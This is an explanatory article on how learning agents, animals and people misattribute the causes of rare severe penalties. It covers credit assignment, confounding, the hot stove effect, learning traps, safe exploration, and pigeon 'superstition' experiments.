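# Causal misattribution when agents learn from rare severe penalties

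## What it means to blame the wrong cause for a penalty

Causal misattribution is the mistake of treating something as the cause of an outcome when it only happened to be present. Animals and people make it, as does software that learns by trial and error, including language models. It is easy to make when penalties are rare and severe, because the learner has only one or two bad experiences from which to work out what it did wrong, and many things besides the cause were present each time. Psychologists were writing about a related problem in pigeons by the 1940s, and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described a version of it for machines in 1961.

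Suppose a robot that carries parcels around an office building makes 1,000 trips and falls down a stairwell on one of them. On that trip the floor was wet, a door was open, a red sign was in view, and the robot had just turned left. In this example, the water caused the fall. The robot drove onto the wet stretch at full speed, its wheels lost their grip, and a few seconds later it slid over the edge. It would have fallen whichever way it steered. The cleaners put out the red sign whenever they mop, so the sign usually accompanies the water. The open door was a coincidence. The robot doesn't have this explanation, only its record of the trips.

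### Agents, penalties and credit

The robot is an agent, which means that it chooses actions and changes its behaviour in response to outcomes. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that may observe part of its surroundings before each action and may receive a number, the reward, afterwards. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and it learns by changing the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. An episode is one run from start to finish, here one trip. A penalty is a negative reward, and a feature is any property of the situation that the agent can register, such as the open door or the colour of the sign.

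Suppose each delivery earns the robot 1 point and the fall loses it 1,000 points. Over its 1,000 trips, the robot earns 999 points and loses 1,000, so the fall outweighs all the deliveries combined. A rare severe penalty is a large loss like this one that follows only a small share of actions or episodes. It can be rare because its cause is uncommon or because the cause often does no harm. The hazard rate is the probability that the penalty follows when its real cause is present. If the robot falls on one wet floor in twenty, the hazard rate is one in twenty.

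After the fall, the robot has to work out which earlier action or feature was responsible. This problem is called credit assignment, a term that covers blame too. Minsky asked how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions that went into it. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with compliments on a dinner. A cook who hears "the seasoning was perfect" knows what to repeat, but one who hears "great dinner!" doesn't know which part of the cooking deserved the praise. A bare penalty is similarly vague, because the robot can learn from −1,000 how bad the outcome was but not why it happened.

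Pignatelli and colleagues define credit as a function that takes a context, an action and a goal, and returns a measure of the action's influence on reaching that goal. They leave the measure open because the choice involves a trade-off. Many learning programs use the action value, written q(s, a), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. Action values are comparatively easy to learn, but they measure statistical correlation. If an agent's only left turn at a wet stairwell came just before a fall, its estimated value of turning left there drops, whether or not the turn contributed to the fall. A measure of causal influence would be more reliable when circumstances change, but it is much harder to learn from experience.

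### Correlation, cause and intervention

Two things are correlated when the presence of one changes the probability of the other, which can happen without either causing the other. The standard example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is a barometer and a storm. Air pressure affects both, so the barometer's reading helps to predict the storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. In the robot's building, mopping plays the role of air pressure because it produces both the red sign and the water. A robot that sees the sign should raise its estimate of the chance of falling, but putting the sign in a dry corridor doesn't make a fall more likely.

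The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(fall | sign) is the probability of a fall given that the robot observes a sign. P(fall | do(sign)) is the probability of a fall when somebody puts a sign there. In this example, P(fall | sign) is higher than P(fall), while P(fall | do(sign)) equals P(fall).

Setting one feature or action by hand, leaving the rest alone, and watching whether the outcome changes is an intervention, and it is the test of cause that this subject relies on. It has to be a clean change. The encyclopedia gives four conditions, from work by the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, and all of them apply to moving the sign:

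- Whoever moves the sign must alone determine whether it is there.
- The move must not affect the robot by some other route, as it would if the sign blocked the corridor and forced a swerve.
- Nothing that itself causes falls may influence the decision to move the sign. Choosing wet days for the test would break this condition.
- The other causes of falls, the water among them, must stay as they were.

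An agent's own actions can serve as interventions, but they often don't meet these conditions. Suppose the robot's policy makes it turn left when, and only when, the door is open. The left turn and the open door then always occur together, however many trips the robot makes. Features that always occur together in the data are confounded, and an agent cannot tell from observation alone which of them matters.

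*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sorts causal questions into three levels called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing questions are about what an observation implies about the rest of the situation. Doing questions are about what will happen if the agent acts, such as whether braking hard will avoid an accident. Imagining questions are about what caused a past outcome, such as whether braking hard prevented an accident. Blaming the wet floor for a particular fall raises an imagining question, which is whether the robot would have fallen on a dry floor. The robot's record contains only the trip that took place. To prevent future falls, it is enough to answer a doing question, which demands less of the learner.

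Psychologists apply a version of the same test to actions by comparing the probability of the penalty when the animal makes a response with its probability when the animal does not. If the probabilities are equal, the experimenter is not punishing the response, however often it coincides with the penalty. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, point out that even in a carefully designed experiment an animal can attribute a shock to what it did, to something in its surroundings, or to both. When a supervisor penalizes misconduct only after noticing it, the penalty depends on both the misconduct and the noticing, so the cause the agent encounters can differ from the one the designer intends.

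### Four ways to get it wrong

**Blaming the wrong feature.** The robot starts to avoid open doors or red signs, and crosses the next unmarked wet floor as fast as before. The door and the sign are both spurious features, meaning that they go together with the penalty in the robot's experience without causing it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the machine-learning literature, separates correlations that exist in the world from correlations that arise only in the learner's sample. The sign's correlation is the first kind, because cleaners put signs next to water. The door's correlation is a coincidence in a sample with one fall, and more falls would probably remove it, though they would do little to separate the sign from the water. Avoiding red signs even protects the robot until it meets a wet floor with no sign, such as after a pipe bursts.

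**An agent can blame the wrong step in time.** The robot's mistake was driving onto the water at full speed. Its last action before the penalty was the left turn, but it was already sliding by then. Pignatelli and colleagues give a small example with the same structure, in which the first action determines the outcome whatever the agent does later. The later actions therefore deserve no special credit, even though they are closer to the outcome.

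Stolyarova (2018), in *Solving the Credit Assignment Problem With the Prefrontal Cortex*, calls the search for the right step temporal credit assignment and the search for the right feature structural credit assignment, and notes that brains often have to do both at once. She writes that a learner might assign credit by cause, by closeness in time, or by how often an action preceded the outcome. On the robot's fatal trip, a learner going by closeness would blame the left turn. One going by frequency would probably blame driving forward, since the robot does that more than anything else. Only a learner going by cause would blame the speed on the wet floor. Brains favour closeness partly because nerve cells keep a short-lived trace of recent activity, which allows a delayed reward to strengthen the behaviour that led to it. But when many stimuli occur during the delay, the same signal can strengthen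 irrelevant ones that came just before the outcome.

Programs can also err by treating every step alike. Some common methods for training language models apply one score for a whole episode to everything the model did. When a model uses outside software for a long task, an episode may run from ten to more than a hundred turns. Zhang (2026) observes in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that one wrong tool call at turn 3 then receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

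**The robot may blame too broad a class of things.** It then avoids everything red, or all corridors near stairs, or it stops leaving the depot. Some breadth is necessary, since a robot that learned to avoid only this puddle at this stairwell would have learned almost nothing. The error is extending the blame to situations where the cause doesn't operate. Lamba, Nassar and colleagues (2023), in *Prefrontal cortex state representations shape human credit assignment*, call this credit spreading. Their everyday example is a job applicant who meets several interviewers and forms a single average opinion of them all instead of learning how honest each one is. In their investment game, people spread credit more after losses than after gains, which is a reason to expect this error after penalties. Animal researchers similarly distinguish punishment, which suppresses the particular response that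 brought the shock, from conditioned fear, which also suppresses other behaviour.

**The robot may draw no connection at all.** It records the loss and goes on as before, or it lowers its estimate of how well things are going in general without tying the loss to anything it did. *Ultrasound modulation of macaque prefrontal cortex selectively alters credit assignment–related activity* describes the latter condition in monkeys. Without credit assignment, the value an animal puts on a choice roughly reflects how good its surroundings were at the time, rather than what the choice caused.

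Some of these errors do more harm than others. An old argument holds that seeing a false cause is usually less harmful than missing a real one. *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information* gives the example of an animal that wastes some energy if it mistakes a branch for a snake, but may die if it mistakes a snake for a branch. The paper adds that the advantage can shrink or reverse in other settings. The argument fits overbroad blame well, because a robot that avoids all corridors near stairs is slow but safe. It fits the other false causes less well. A robot that blames the door takes needless detours around open doors, and is in as much danger on the next wet floor as a robot that learned nothing.

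### Related names in three literatures

Researchers in different fields have named parts of this problem separately, and their names do not match the four errors one to one.

The term *causal confusion* comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes copied policies that fail because they misidentify the causes of the expert's actions, as when a driving program brakes because the brake light on its dashboard is on. The term now covers any learned policy or reward that relies on correlates of the right cause and fails when the correlation breaks. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes a reward that depends on a feature z₁ and not on z₂. Because the two are highly correlated in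 the training data, a program that only minimises its prediction error may learn to treat z₂ as relevant. If z₁ is the water and z₂ is the sign, this is the robot blaming the wrong feature. The mistake may not show in training performance. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from camera images, shows for a simple linear model that wrongly learned weights can produce the same actions as the correct ones until the correlations in the input change. Causal confusion therefore covers blaming the wrong feature, but it involves timing only where, as with the brake light, the program mistakes an effect of an action for its cause.

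Psychologists use *superstition* for behaviour that an agent keeps up because it once happened to precede an outcome it did not affect. Skinner (1948), in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, applied the term to birds that acted "as if there were a causal relation" between their movements and the arrival of food, although *Predictable Peckers*, a letter in the psychology magazine *Observer*, reports that later research contradicts his explanation, which relied on accidental pairing. The error is mostly about timing, since the agent credits an action with what came after it. Superstition can involve avoidance as well as ritual, as *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* (2026) illustrates with spilt salt and broken mirrors. Avoidance is the form to expect after a penalty. If a robot is penalised just after a harmless left turn and never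 turns left again, it cannot collect the uneventful left turns that would show the turn to be harmless.

*Shortcut learning* is the broadest of the three. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives a more formal definition, in which only some input features are relevant to solving the task as intended. A correlation between any other feature and the target is spurious, even if it is perfect, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. This covers wrong features and often overbroad classes too, as when an image classifier labels abstract patterns as guitars. But the definition depends on what somebody intended. For a program that sorts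 pictures of land birds from water birds, the background is a shortcut only because its makers wanted it to look at the bird. Water on a floor makes wheels slip whatever the designer intended, so the robot's fall has a cause that an intervention could uncover.

The survey also warns about the word "confounder", which many machine-learning papers use for the shortcut feature itself. In causal analysis a confounder is a common cause, so in the robot's case it would be the mopping, not the sign. None of the three names covers an agent that doesn't connect the penalty to anything. Such an agent fails at credit assignment without forming a false belief, and a test that looks only for reliance on the wrong cue would miss that failure.

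## Formal analysis: what a few penalties can and cannot reveal

If a penalty has a single cause, its occurrence rules out only the features that were absent at the time. How much an agent can learn from this depends mainly on how many features it registers and how often the real cause does harm. Elementary probability quantifies both effects.

### Counting the suspects

Suppose an agent observes one feature that causes the penalty and 1,000 irrelevant features, each present in half of all episodes, independently of the others. The cause is present at every penalty, so the agent can rule out any feature that was missing from at least one. An irrelevant feature has a 0.5ᵏ chance of being present at all of the first k penalties, so the expected number not yet ruled out is 1,000 × 0.5ᵏ, which is 500 after one penalty, about 31 after five and about one after ten.

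Ten penalties have only about a 38% chance of eliminating every irrelevant feature, and it takes fifteen to raise that chance above 95%. An agent that falls once in 1,000 trips, like the parcel robot, would need about 15,000 trips to collect fifteen penalties.

Common features are harder to rule out. A feature present in 90% of episodes has a 35% chance of being present at all ten penalties, and one that is always present, such as driving forward, can never be ruled out this way. The list of possible causes also grows if the harm may require two features together. The 1,000 irrelevant features form 499,500 pairs, and after five penalties about 490 of those pairs remain possible, in addition to the 31 single features.

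Safe episodes can also narrow the list of possible causes. If the cause always brings the penalty, any feature present in a safe episode cannot be the cause. Each safe episode then rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so nine of them reduce the 500 left by the first penalty to about one. An agent with hundreds of safe episodes on record could almost certainly identify the cause after a single penalty.

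When the hazard rate is 1%, safe episodes are far less useful, because an uneventful episode is likely even when the cause is present. By Bayes' rule, each safe exposure multiplies the suspect's odds by 0.99, since a safe outcome has a probability of 0.99 if the suspect is the cause and 1 if the cause is something that was absent. It takes about 69 safe exposures to halve the odds and 299 to reach 95% confidence, meaning that a real cause would have had less than a 5% chance of doing no harm.

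| Hazard rate | Safe exposures that halve a suspect's odds | Safe exposures for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | one clears the suspect | 1 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

When the hazard rate is low, the last column is roughly three divided by that rate. An agent that doesn't know the rate is worse off, because a long safe record may only mean that the suspect is a cause that rarely does harm.

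A further difficulty is that the real cause also builds up a safe record. When it and an irrelevant feature are both present in a safe episode, both lose the same 1% and their relative odds do not change. Episodes with only one of them do change the odds, but if the two are equally common, these changes nearly cancel over a long record. At a low hazard rate, almost all the evidence that separates equally common features therefore comes from the penalties. Safe episodes mainly help by lowering the odds of features that are much more common than the cause. If one feature was present in 900 safe episodes and another in 100, the extra 800 exposures cut the more common one's relative odds by a factor of about 3,000.

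Neither kind of evidence can separate confounded features, such as a left turn and an open door that always occur together. Under Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds that either feature is the cause by the same number, so the ratio between the two odds never changes.

An agent can in principle separate the effects of features that almost always occur together, but only slowly. Suppose one wet floor in a hundred has no red sign and the hazard rate is one in twenty. The robot then falls on an unmarked wet floor about once for every 2,000 wet floors it crosses, and it needs such a fall to rule out the sign as the cause.

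### The price of deliberate tests

An agent that can set features by hand can search for the cause directly instead of waiting for informative accidents. It can run an episode with half of the suspected features present and the other half absent. If the cause always brings the penalty, the outcome shows which half contains it, and the agent then divides that half again. Mathematicians call this group testing, and *Group Testing* (2019) surveys the theory for both reliable and noisy tests. According to *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2018), finding k causes among p items takes about k log₂(p/k) reliable tests when p is large. Finding one cause among 1,000 features therefore takes about ten tests, and about five of them end in the penalty because the cause is in the half that is present about every other time.

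Five penalties may be too many if each is severe, but the agent can incur fewer by running more tests. Testing the possible causes one at a time takes about 500 tests on average but incurs only one penalty. Testing them in groups of 32, and then one by one within the group that contains the cause, takes about 33 tests and incurs at most two. If the robot loses 1 point per test, for a missed delivery, and 1,000 points per fall, it loses about 1,500 points testing one by one, 2,000 with groups of 32, and 5,000 with the halving search, which uses the fewest tests.

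All three searches assume that one feature is enough to cause the harm. If the harm requires two features together and the agent puts them in different halves, neither half triggers the penalty, so the search goes wrong.

At a hazard rate of 1%, a single safe run is only weak evidence that the cause lies outside the tested half, so the agent has to repeat each test until the penalty occurs or until it has 299 safe exposures. A test takes about 95 exposures on average if the tested half contains the cause, and all 299 if it doesn't. Ten halvings therefore take about 2,000 exposures and incur about five penalties. Each test that includes the cause has a 5% chance of missing it, so the chance that the search goes wrong somewhere is more than one in five.

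Cleverer test designs would not help much. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* shows that when a cause often fails to produce its effect, the required number of tests is the noiseless number divided by the test's capacity, the most information one test can carry. At a 1% hazard rate, the capacity is about 0.005 bits, compared with one bit for a reliable test. By this formula, finding one cause among 1,000 takes about 1,900 exposures.

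Passive observation takes about as long as deliberate testing. If the cause is present in half of all episodes and does harm 1% of the time, a penalty occurs once every 200 episodes on average, so ten penalties take about 2,000 episodes. Deliberate testing halves the number of penalties in this case. More importantly, it can separate confounded features, which passive observation never does.

These figures show why simulators and replay are useful. The total loss from a search is the number of exposures times the loss per exposure, plus the number of penalties times the loss per penalty. A simulator reduces the loss from a penalty to some computing time, so five falls matter no more than five deliveries.

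Replay can also reduce the number of exposures needed. A hazard rate of 1% often means that the cause does harm only in combination with conditions that the agent doesn't record, such as a worn tyre or a heavy parcel. All of those conditions were present in a recorded failure. If the replay restores them exactly, the failure recurs every time until the agent removes something the failure depends on, so one run can replace 299.

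A simulator can reveal only the causes its makers built into it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) argues that sufficiently general agents will still meet new situations in use, even if they are trained entirely in laboratory settings where every error is recoverable.

### The hot stove effect

The calculations so far assume that the agent keeps encountering the suspected causes. After a severe penalty it may avoid them, and then it gets no more evidence about them. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. They argue that any process that repeats what has succeeded is biased against options that at first look worse than they are, and so against risky and unfamiliar options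 in particular. An agent corrects an overestimate because it keeps choosing the option, but an underestimate persists because the agent avoids the option.

Suppose an action pays +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. Its mean payoff is 9.5 − 5 = +4.5, so an agent with no better alternative should keep taking it. A learner that quits as soon as its running average turns negative will quit if it has a loss in any of its first ten tries, because even nine gains followed by a loss leave a total of 90 − 100 = −10. The chance of this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the first loss comes on the eleventh try, the total is exactly zero and the learner continues. Some learners that get through the first ten tries quit after a later cluster of losses, so in the long run about 53% of all learners abandon an action that was worth taking.

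The opposite mistake, persisting with an action that loses on average, corrects itself. If the loss had a probability of 0.15, the mean payoff would be −6.5, and some lucky learners would begin with a long run of gains. All of them would eventually quit, once their losses outweighed those gains.

In this example the action does cause the losses, and the learner is wrong only about whether it is worth the risk. The same mechanism also keeps false blame from being corrected, as with the harmless left turn that the robot never repeats. At a hazard rate of 5%, the robot would need 59 safe left turns to clear the suspicion, but it makes none. Avoidance does not create the false belief, however. *Computation in Psychotherapy* argues that in anxiety, avoidance can slow the correction of a belief but cannot by itself strengthen it.

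A learner can develop this bias without avoiding an option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2020) considers a learner that only samples an option less after a bad start. The option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The learner tries it twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. It then averages all its samples. The expected final average is −0.141, although the true mean is zero, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average.

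This happens because the first impression keeps more weight when fewer tries follow it. If the first two tries average +1, ten more follow, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, only one more follows, and the expected final average is −2/3, which is four times as far from zero.

Denrell proves that the bias holds for any payoff distribution, provided that the learner takes more samples after a better start. After the first round, the expected final average is u + w(x̄₁ − u), where u is the true mean, x̄₁ is the first-round average and w is the first round's share of all samples. A higher x̄₁ leads to a larger second round and therefore a smaller w. The covariance between x̄₁ and w is thus negative, so the expected final average across all possible first rounds is below u. When payoffs are normally distributed, the bias is also proportional to the standard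 deviation, which suggests that highly variable payoffs are especially prone to it. In the +10/−100 example, the standard deviation is about 24, more than five times the mean.

Careful reasoning removes only part of the problem. Denrell's Bayesian learner starts from the true distribution of means and accounts for how much data it has. The average belief among such learners is correct, but more than half still underrate their option if payoffs and means are normally distributed. Learners with low estimates stopped sampling early and hold moderate views based on little data, while a minority with high estimates sampled more and hold more extreme views.

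That majority result does not carry over directly to rare penalties. After ten tries of the +10/−100 action, 60% of learners have seen no loss and believe the action yields +10, while the other 40% have quit with a negative average. Early on, most learners are too optimistic about a rare severe penalty and a large minority are far too pessimistic. The optimists will correct their estimates if they continue, but the pessimists won't correct theirs because they have stopped trying the action.

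Common learning programs show the same bias. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) analyse ε-greedy, a method that usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and sometimes picks at random. It chooses between a safe lever that always gives a reward of 0 and a risky one that gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have the same average reward in the long run, but if the share of random picks shrinks slowly towards zero, the probability of choosing the safe lever approaches one. While the risky lever's observed average is above zero, the program pulls it often, so the average changes quickly. Once the average is below zero, the program pulls that lever only on random picks, so the average hardly changes and spends most of its time below zero.

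*Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* reports a similar pattern in a standard model of trial-and-error learning. The model avoids a risky option too much when it weights recent payoffs heavily, nearly always picks the option that currently looks best, or does both.

Haupt and Narayanan prove that either of two corrections restores neutrality in the cases they study. One gives more weight to payoffs from actions that the program was unlikely to choose at the time. The other adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions with little data, so the program tries them again. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning also reduces the bias, but makes the learner more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

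The evidence from people is mixed. In a laboratory in Kyoto, 42 students chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons, seeing only the payoff of the button they pressed. One always paid 3 points. The other paid 4 points with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, for a mean of 3.2. The students chose the risky button 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. People who rely on a few recent outcomes will often have seen no zeros and should prefer the risky button, while the hot stove effect turns them against it. In another problem, the risky button paid 32 points with probability 0.1. Both tendencies then favoured the safe button, and the students chose the risky one only 22% of the time.

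This pattern fits a hot stove effect about as strong as the reliance on small samples. But the experiment had no comparison group that saw the payoffs of both buttons, so an ordinary dislike of risk could explain part of the result. The worst outcome in the experiment was also only zero.

*Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* did include that comparison. Participants chose between options while one of them gradually became better or worse. When they saw only the payoffs of the options they chose, they made the better choice 44% of the time when the changing option was improving and 67% when it was declining. When they saw every payoff, the figures were 52% and 64%, which is about half the gap. Some of the gap may arise because people who stop choosing an option can't see it improve, but people adapted more slowly to improvement than to decline even when they could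 see every payoff.

Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested false beliefs about losses more directly in *The road not taken*. They gave 301 people two bags with identical mixtures of coloured balls. The first 16 draws, 12 from one bag and 4 from the other, misled people into thinking that the colours depended on the bag. Participants then learned that one colour would lose them points, and made 84 draws of their own. Three in four balls brought a loss for one group, and one in four for the other.

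The researchers measured the false belief as the difference people perceived between the two bags. This difference fell from 14 percentage points to 1 when losses were frequent, but only from 9 to 7 when they were infrequent. The remaining bias was small, and a loss on one draw in four is far from rare, but the result is in the direction the theory predicts. In a version with gains and no losses, neither group had a reliable bias at the end.

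### Attention to too few features

An agent can also avoid a whole class of situations, not just one option as in the examples so far, because it has settled on too simple a rule. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, describe an environment where only objects with both of two features do harm. Such an object hurts an agent, which then notices one of the features and stops paying attention to the other. The agent avoids everything with the feature it noticed, including objects that are harmless because they lack the other one. Since it never approaches those, it never discovers the mistake, even though every object always gives the same result.

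They simulated this with a model of category learning that shifts its attention towards features that have predicted outcomes. Objects with both features lost the model 5 points, and all others earned it 1. When the model saw outcomes only for objects it approached, it fell into the trap and went on avoiding some good objects. It escaped if the researchers showed it every outcome or switched off its shifts of attention. It also escaped when it received the same amount of feedback but on randomly chosen trials. This suggests the model stayed in the trap because its own choices determined which outcomes it missed, not because it had too little information.

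In the accompanying experiment, 101 people collected honey from 16 varieties of cartoon bee. A quarter of the varieties, those with a particular combination of two features, stung. Honey earned 2 cents and a sting cost 10. Half of the participants learned what a hive contained only if they tried to harvest it, while the others learned it either way. In a final test without feedback, participants with full information made the right choice 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for those who had seen only the results of their own harvests. The group with partial information also made choices that fitted a one-feature rule more closely, and estimated on average that 36% of hives were dangerous, when 25% were. The groups did not differ reliably in points earned, partly because a few people with full information approached almost every hive.

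Warnings and changes to the task have done little to prevent the trap. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) found that people fell into it despite several changes designed to prevent it. According to the summary in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021), fewer than a quarter of those who saw only their own outcomes learned the two-feature rule. Adding randomness to the outcomes, hiding some features at random, and giving each bee distinctive marks all had limited success. Where these changes reduced use of the one-feature rule, they also reduced use of the correct rule.

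Li and colleagues then changed how often losses occurred. In one version, 12 of the 16 bees gave 1 point and 4 took away 3 points. In the other, 12 took away 1 point and 4 gave 3. Among people who saw only their own outcomes, the odds of ending with the two-feature rule rather than a one-feature rule were about eight times higher when losses were frequent and small. A second experiment with 198 people replicated the effect. Telling participants beforehand how many bees were dangerous helped during learning but made no difference by the final test.

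The researchers suggest that frequent losses make people more attentive, but the design also allows a simpler explanation, which is that frequent losses give people more evidence when their rule is wrong. When losses are rare, a person with a one-feature rule approaches eight harmless bees and avoids four others that are also harmless, so never sees the rule fail. When losses are frequent, the same kind of rule leads the person to approach four harmless bees and four harmful ones, and the stings show that the rule is wrong.

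Research with children also suggests that evidence is the crucial factor. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2021) used a similar task in which most objects earned a star or sticker and a quarter took away two. Only 10% of adults identified the two-feature rule, compared with 70% of children aged four to seven. The researchers had excluded 31 children whose answers contradicted what they had seen, but children still did better in a further experiment without that exclusion.

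Adults and children made similar guesses about which objects would be bad. But when the youngest children, aged four and five, expected an object to be bad, they still tried it about 76% of the time, compared with only 6% for adults. When the researchers gave adults the kind of evidence that children had gathered, the adults learned like children. The children's curiosity did not earn them more rewards in the short run, since four- and five-year-olds finished with fewer stickers than the adults had stars.

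### When avoidance is the right choice

Those stickers support a serious reply to the whole argument. Exploration risks further penalties, and if one would be ruinous, an agent may do best to stay ignorant. Suppose that the −100 in the earlier example meant the end of the agent's working life. The agent would earn 190 points on average before that happened. A safe action that earned only 1 point per try would overtake that total after 190 tries.

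The same reasoning can justify avoiding things that are almost certainly harmless. After its first fall, an agent with 500 irrelevant suspects and one real one might give each about a one in 500 chance of being the cause. If the hazard rate is one in twenty and the penalty for a fall is 1,000 points, passing any one suspect has an expected loss of 0.1 points, so a detour that loses 0.2 points is not worth taking. If the penalty is a million points, the expected loss is 100 points, and the agent should take the detour around every suspect. It can do this without holding any false belief, so avoidance alone does not prove misattribution.

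Liaw and Plaut (2025) make the case formally in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In their model, an agent sees a situation and either acts or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and doesn't reveal what reward acting would have given. The reward for acting is at most 1 but can be negative without limit. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that similar situations give similar rewards. It tries to keep its regret low, where regret is the difference between the reward from the best possible choices and the reward it gets.

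They prove that an agent that acts on the first round regardless of the situation can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. The usual advice to try everything once and the bonus that Haupt and Narayanan add for actions with little data both assume that the agent can make up for a bad result later, which may not be possible here.

No strategy, however cautious, can always keep the shortfall small. Suppose an agent has T rounds and every situation is at distance T from the familiar one. In one possible world acting always yields 1, and in another it yields 1 − LT, where L measures how quickly payoffs can worsen with distance. The agent cannot tell the two apart without acting. Acting even once in the harmful world loses LT − 1, while never acting in the harmless one forgoes T. Liaw and Plaut recommend abstaining throughout in this case.

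Between these extremes, they offer a method that acts only when the situation is close enough to the familiar one and the evidence so far does not show that acting is harmful. If situations come from a fixed distribution, the method's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. But this guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation, so it would be of little use to an agent with 1,000 features.

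An agent that can't safely experiment or remain ignorant may be able to ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. They prove that, in general, the agent must either keep asking constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that the agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, both the rate of questions and the shortfall in performance can fall towards zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* adds a practical condition, which is that the agent must recognise when a situation is unlike any it has met before, or it won't know when to ask.

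## Animal experiments on coincidence, poison and shock

An agent that starts out suspecting 1,000 irrelevant features equally, each present half the time, still suspects about 500 after its first penalty. Yet a rat that falls ill once after tasting something new may avoid that taste for weeks. It can learn this fast because it suspects some causes more than others. Experiments since the 1940s show which causes animals favour, and when this leads them to blame the wrong thing.

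### Food at fixed times

The best-known experiment on coincidence used rewards, not penalties. Skinner kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put them in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock brought a food hopper within reach for five seconds at regular intervals, often every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed clear habits. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads from side to side.

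Skinner attributed this behavior to accidental reinforcement. If a bird happens to be turning when food arrives, it turns more often, so it is more likely to be turning when food next arrives. The interval has to be short at first, because during a long wait the bird repeats the action many times without getting food, and the habit fades. But an established habit could last a long time. One pigeon that hopped from side to side made more than 10,000 hops after the food stopped before it largely stopped hopping.

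Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with more careful records. Four pigeons received food either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals averaging 8 seconds, again regardless of what they did, while an observer logged their behaviour with push buttons. Soon after eating, the birds turned, flapped their wings or pecked the floor, among other things. As the next meal approached, each bird settled into one activity, which for all four eventually became pecking the wall near the food opening.

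Accidental reinforcement doesn't explain either part of this pattern. The early activities rarely coincided with food, so food could hardly have strengthened them, and the wall-pecking replaced behaviour that had coincided with food much more often. Steele (2019) reports in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)* that during its first seven sessions, one bird had its head in the food opening for over 90% of the last two seconds before each meal. By Skinner's reasoning that habit should have grown stronger, but in the eighth session the bird abruptly switched to pecking the wall, which it had not done before, and kept pecking from then on. Steele adds that Skinner's paper does not report how closely each habit coincided with food, although his explanation depends on it.

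Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that pigeons peck in anticipation of food because food itself makes them peck. They accepted that this didn't explain every case, since one of their birds kept its head in the food opening for weeks before it began to peck.

In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) saw hardly any pecking in most of their experiments, but their pigeons still behaved like one another. After eating, the birds tended to walk away from the hopper, then return and step from side to side along the wall, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts. This behaviour appeared within the first two sessions, which left little time for chance pairings with food to build it up.

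Timberlake and Lucas also tested accidental reinforcement directly. They trained two birds to peck the wall for food and two to turn in circles, so that these actions would often coincide with food once it came regardless of what the birds did. Both actions soon declined, and the usual stepping and bobbing took over. In another experiment, they withheld food if a bird was close to the hopper during the wait. All four birds still began by stepping and bobbing there, and one continued even though it lost food by doing so. The others changed their behaviour, but mostly to behaviours also seen in the earlier experiments. Consequences therefore had some influence, mainly over which of a few existing behaviours a bird showed.

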